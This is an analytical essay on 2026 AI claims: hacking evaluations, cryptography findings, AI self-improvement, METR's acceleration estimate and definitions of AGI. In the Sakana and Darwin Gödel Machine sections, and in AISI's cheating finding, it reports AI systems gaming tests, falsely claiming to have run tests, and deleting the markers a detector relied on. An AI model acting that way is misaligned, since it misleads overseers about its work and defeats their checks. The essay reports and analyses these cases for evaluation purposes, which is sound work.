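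His experience is good evidence that Mythos Preview found little in curl that other tools had missed, but we can infer little from it about software that is less well maintained. Other AI tools had been scanning curl for most of a year, leading to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, so few easy flaws were left. Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do much better elsewhere. The same report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

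The scan also tested only whether the model could find flaws. Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Outside evidence supports the company on this point. Epoch AI combined the hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit-writing, into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

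Some sceptics had objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did just as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributed this partly to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview that testers had measured. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

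It is less clear that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in a piece of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in the first place. AISLE also has a commercial interest, since it makes one of the AI tools that had already scanned curl.

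The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is weaker evidence of Mythos Preview's ability than it looks, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI seems right that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which is a substantial improvement for overworked maintainers.

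### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Each puzzle tests only one skill, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, taking over a small company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

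In May AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit, so an attacker who used more computing might have done better with it.

Both ranges were much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The AI started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The designers had also made sure there was a route through each range by planting weaknesses for the AI to find. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

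AISI removed that last advantage from Zero Energy, a test it built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test as a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no planted route. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken through it with no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

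AISI got this result after switching off the safeguards that make the public models refuse such work, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The error may have decided the outcome of some runs, but it can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and still failed.

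Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It rightly adds that the test doesn't show that anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. A real defender might notice the intruder within those five hours and cut it off.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this particular network. If the true success rate were below 78%, such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do against a different one. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, often failed on other targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports on attempts to find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges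 rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of those rated elite. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ratings are a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

Test scores can also mislead if a model cheats. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers need to check both what an agent did and whether it reached the goal.

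The Zero Energy result still matters for real companies, many of which have weaker security than the simulated one and nobody monitoring their systems at night. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Safeguards on the public models may protect companies for only a limited time. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that open-weight models might not keep up with the latest jumps in capability.

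### A result anyone can repeat

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery about cryptography that outsiders could check. ECDSA, a very widely used method for signing digital messages, relies on mathematical curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the curves come from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve that it secretly knew how to break. In the best-known story, which was more innocent, NSA employee Jerry Solinas recalled making the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

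According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning that story. In under half an hour, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the date and time in 1997 or 1998.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own program to test it. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the starting times, from which anyone can regenerate the seeds. Each seed is 20 bytes long, so a wrong method would have practically no chance of producing even one.

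The answer also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Two cryptographers had described how the NSA might have hidden one if it could choose from about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculates that the agency would have had only about 2³⁰ choices, a trillion times fewer, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves. His calculation allows for the fact that the method produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, though nobody knows why the others are missing.

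As with the Navier–Stokes proof, outsiders can check the answer but not how the AI found it, or how quickly, because Anthropic used an internal model.

### Findings that outsiders cannot check

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The companies did not name the affected methods, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish how they found the weaknesses.

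Some indirect evidence supports the claim. Two fierce competitors made it together, and both are hurrying to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of plan. The US government had also referred to the discoveries on December 2. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that two official notices issued that day are hard to reconcile. In one, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate, or even whether the flaws affect the elliptic curves that Valsorda had just vouched for.

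The case for withholding the details is strong. A software maker can fix an ordinary flaw with an update, but replacing a form of encryption means changing programs and equipment all over the world. Until that was finished, anyone who learned how to exploit a serious weakness might be able to forge signatures or read private messages, including messages they had recorded years earlier. Even naming the method would help attackers find the weakness.

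Secrecy also has drawbacks. Organisations must decide how urgently to spend money on new systems without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, and rival researchers may find the same weaknesses anyway. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't settle how much to publish.

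The companies could make their claim easier to check without revealing the method. Their statement includes no hashes like those Anthropic published for Mythos Preview. Hashes would at least let people confirm later what the two companies had in December. The companies could also let independent cryptographers examine the work in confidence. If a weakness is bad enough to break a system in practice, they could prove it by solving a challenge set by outsiders, without revealing how they solved it.

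## Claims that AI is improving itself

Claims that AI is improving itself are harder to judge than the result of a hacking test, where the AI either takes over the network or doesn't. "Improving itself" can mean anything from a chatbot correcting its own essay to a machine designing its successor.

The idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing breaking codes during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

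Good's premises support the claim that the machine could build a better machine, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Its successor might take a year to design and be only 1% better, and the next 1% might take two years. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Good also assumed a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, whereas today's claims are mostly about AI that speeds up parts of research while people do the rest.

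### Four things called self-improvement

| What happens | What changes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A model criticises its draft and rewrites it | One answer | The model starts the next question no better than before |
| A program rewrites its own harness | The tools, instructions and workflow around the model | The model itself stays the same |
| AI does research tasks for people who build models | The next model, through those people's work | People still choose the goals and judge the results |
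| AI designs and trains its successor, which then does the same | Every part of the system, repeatedly | Perhaps only chips, electricity and the difficulty of the remaining problems |

Only the last row shows a closed loop of the kind Good described. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

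Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a much looser definition. He defined recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" and called it the main driver of recent advances, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic had not achieved recursive self-improvement by the June definition, but it was already well under way by the September one. The two statements are compatible, but someone who reads only the second could think that Anthropic had met the June definition too.

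OpenAI caused similar confusion in February 2026 when it called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and analyse test results. This was impressive engineering help, but people ran the project, so this case belongs in the third row of the table.

### Sakana's faulty test

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrites kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, so Sakana presented the system as AI making AI more efficient. The company claimed that the rewritten kernels typically ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code.

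Sakana's system had language models write many versions of each kernel. A test checked each version's output and measured its speed, and the best versions served as examples for the next round. When outsiders ran the published kernels, they found some of the speed-ups weren't real. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, reported that a kernel supposedly 150 times faster was actually three times slower. Sakana admitted that its system had found a flaw in the test that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel could reuse correct answers the test had left in memory instead of doing the calculation. The company apologised and revised its paper.

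A system can exploit a faulty test without intending to cheat. Suppose one program in a thousand happens to trigger a bug in the test. If the system generates 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one triggers it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 programs, the chance is over 99%. This is the pass@k formula again, but here more attempts make a false success more likely.

The system will then probably choose the faulty program. If correct rewrites are at most twice as fast as the original, a program that skips the work and appears 100 times faster will rank first. A system that learns from its top-scoring programs will then produce more like it. The highest scores therefore most need checking with a second test that the system has had no chance to optimise against.

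### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, some of them at Sakana, had a programming agent rewrite its own harness. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

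The system keeps an archive of agents. It picks one, shows it records of tasks it failed, and has it propose and write a change to its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. Keeping weaker agents matters because some become ancestors of the best ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

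The improvements were sensible, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that produces several solutions and chooses among them. They also helped when the team swapped in other models, so they were not just tricks specific to one model. The agent used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the start and the end, so SWE-bench's serious faults are a poor explanation for the rise in its score.

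Rewriting a harness is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting itself. The experiment supports this, because a version in which the agent making the changes stayed fixed improved less. The self-improvement loop was therefore real, but only inside the harness. The system never retrained Claude, so the model's ability limited how much the agent could improve.

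This system also exploited the way it was scored. Some agents claimed to have run and passed tests when they hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this problem and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The team caught this because the archive recorded every change, and it would have been much harder to catch if the system had also controlled its own records.

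### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data. If the predictions improve, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it undoes the edit and tries something else.

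Over about two days, the agent made roughly 700 attempts and kept about 20 changes. Luck alone could produce that many. If 5% of useless changes appeared to help by chance, 700 of them would yield 35 false successes. Karpathy therefore tried the changes on a larger model, and they still helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

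This result is more modest than Sakana's and much more credible. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so it was not full of easy improvements. But the agent was a powerful commercial model, and the model it improved was far too weak to do research. For this to be self-improvement, the agent would have had to improve a model that could take over the agent's job.

### Why "AI writes most of our code" is not a speed-up

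Companies often cite the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. That figure doesn't measure how much time Claude saved. If Claude writes a program in a minute that would have taken an engineer an hour, and the engineer then spends 50 minutes checking and repairing it, Claude has written all the code but saved only nine minutes.

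Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code is also for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were presumably useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on them.

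Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the eightfold rise is still informative. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would mean either that the other work had also become faster or that code doesn't need a fixed amount of it. One reader objects that people may be testing many more ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before. Because of this possibility, one can't infer the pace of research from the amount of code. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa.

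### Amdahl's law

Engineers have a formula for how much a whole job gains when only part of it becomes faster. It is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes S times faster, where

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half of a job ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole job would be only twice as fast. To make the whole job ten times faster, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of it.

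Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini models, that found a way to make one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so by Amdahl's law the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of that time. Gemini had helped to improve Gemini, but a headline citing the 23% would have greatly exaggerated how much.

Anthropic ran into the same limit when Claude began writing more code and human review became a new bottleneck. The company has since had Claude review every proposed change, and calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Bottlenecks can therefore move, and a limit calculated from how people work today may not hold next year. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has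 become easier.

### Developers who felt faster

The best-known evidence against large speed-ups is a trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The plausible range was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but almost all of it is far from the 20% reduction they believed they had seen.

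The result is now out of date. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) already described it as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and coding agents have improved greatly since. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to newer data on how AI affects developers' speed. In the follow-up trial, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI was probably most useful, and METR began redesigning it.

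Sceptics are wrong to cite the 19% as a measure of today's tools, but the trial also found that programmers misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points. That finding still matters because AI companies rely heavily on asking their staff how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic concedes, citing METR's research, that the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

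Such surveys can mislead in either direction. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

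### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's essay also describes tests that don't depend on anyone's impressions. The company gives each new model it releases the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

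The size of the speed-up depends mainly on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training. The models' results can still be compared because they all started with the same code. Karpathy's agent got only an 11% improvement from code that an expert had already tuned, which is probably a better guide to the gains to expect in well-maintained software.

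Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next, which is much closer to what a research leader does. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

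These percentages make the models look better because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly. In a footnote, it reports a second test of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, in which the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is real evidence of progress, but reports that Claude beats researchers 64% of the time leave out this second test.

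In the most ambitious project, a team of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak model alone, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, which designed all their experiments themselves, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

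However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents may have fitted their solution to the particular test, or the method may simply have worked less well at larger scale, as often happens with promising small experiments by people. In either case, the 97% measures how well the agents did on that test, and the result held up much less well in the setting that matters to the company.

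OpenAI has mostly talked about goals. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company was aiming for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second date is specific enough that missing it would be embarrassing. But "intern" is a poor standard because interns range from people who need constant help to people who write important papers.

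### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

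The published estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based its overall figure of about 2 partly on the redacted evidence, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

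Other reasonable ways of calculating the speed-up gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Outsiders also see only some of the models. Mowshowitz concedes that one can read the public models as showing a single jump, with Mythos Preview, and progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. This is awkward for sceptics, because the data needed to answer their objection come from the company whose progress is in question.

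Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. When Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

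Combined figures can also grow faster when no single company's growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the revenue of the leading AI companies has been growing faster each year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. METR avoided this problem in its main estimate by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

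There are reasons to trust METR's judgement despite the redactions. Anthropic did not pay METR, apart from giving it free use of its models for the work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because the finding exceeded these expectations, it is less likely to reflect confirmation bias. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

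The news reports made the findings sound a little firmer. Chan and Huamani write that the researchers found there were no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes more carefully that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how hard METR looked or what it might have missed.

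METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's figures cover only tasks with clear answers. AI may be improving more slowly at research that is hard to grade, and the slower progress would be harder to notice.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. It must also be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would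 also meet the threshold, but the company says this is not close.

In August Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report, but the available measurements are far too rough to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the factor-of-two threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

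On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published a report saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements don't contradict each other, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the headline "Anthropic says AI has doubled its rate of progress" would be wrong, because Anthropic told investors what it expects, not what it has observed.

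Acting on a forecast is sensible for a safety policy because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic has admitted that it recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is much harder to check. The company has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge whether the prediction was reasonable, though they may eventually learn whether it was right.

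### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the overall rate of progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for other assumptions.

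Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so making researchers four times as productive only doubles the rate at which they find better methods. Finding better methods two to three times as fast would therefore require researchers to be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

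Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal AI models, and Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with the modelled estimate. The agreement is weak support, because the model is rough and METR's trial showed this sort of self-estimate to be unreliable. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up would also mean that less than a tenth of the researchers' original work is still done at human speed. That is a demanding condition, though Anthropic's essay describes choosing a direction as only a "single-digit fraction" of the work.

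### When improvement would run away

Good's intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate, not just to be fast. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency.

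Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. For efficiency to double again, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but twice as many AI researchers now supply that effort. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling of efficiency, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 months |
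| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, about 41 months for r = 2 and about nine years for r = 1.2. Real software would reach some limit first. The table also shows that an r above 1 can mean fairly gentle acceleration, although fully automated research might begin with doublings much shorter than 12 months.

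Nobody knows the value of r for today's AI. Epoch AI's *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024) examined past progress in several kinds of software and found estimates both above and below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The historical records measure what people achieved as their teams and computing power grew, so they are weak evidence about what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

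The strongest reason for doubt is that experiments need chips. In Cotra's model, with labour and computing equally important, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would produce only about 1.4 times as much research. The loop would then accelerate only if r were above 2, which is possible but well above Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate.

Those who expect a runaway reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a test needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the condition for a runaway is again r above 1. This argument holds as long as researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the experiments grow along with the models and chips remain scarce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined the question with data from four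 AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In one version of their analysis, researchers could largely make up for a lack of computing power. In another, which assumed that useful experiments must be close to the largest scale, they could hardly do so.

Better models may also choose better experiments and waste fewer chips, gains that a count of researchers does not include. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well, and that few advances come from sudden brilliant ideas. The company admits that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose a research direction.

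METR's doubling doesn't settle the question, because a powerful new tool could double the pace for a while even if r were below 1, until the easier improvements ran out. Anthropic's chip supply and staff were also growing, whereas r describes what AI would achieve alone on fixed hardware. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) within a year. That argument depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. A better sign of a runaway would be progress that kept getting faster over several generations of models while the company's chips and staff stayed roughly constant.

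A closed loop would also need a reliable way to judge its own improvements. People discovered the flaw in Sakana's test by running the kernels, and found out from the records that the agent had removed its detector's markers. If each generation of AI designed the tests for the next, a mistake in one test could persist through many generations, and scores could rise even if the models had not improved.

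## Why claims of AGI and superintelligence are hard to test

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing about the new model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Further tests of the model would not settle that question, because definitions of AGI conflict. It was much easier to define what would count as proving the Riemann hypothesis, because its exact statement was in Mathlib long before anyone proved it.

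Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is hard to test because "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, software can't qualify until it can also control robots that lay bricks and look after patients.

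The definition became more specific once money depended on it. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that for years Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, this would happen only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were owed, about $100 billion in total. Profit is far easier to measure than intelligence, but it also depends on how much a company charges and how many people subscribe. With enough subscribers, a company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre chatbot.

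In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. This was an improvement, since the company would no longer be the only judge of its own success. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison interprets as the end of the AGI clause. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, he noted that the term no longer had any contractual effect.

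OpenAI also defines AGI more loosely, as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. This definition leaves out autonomy and economic value, so a system could meet it without being able to do anyone's job.

### Google DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which runs from no AI to a system that outperforms all humans.

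| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

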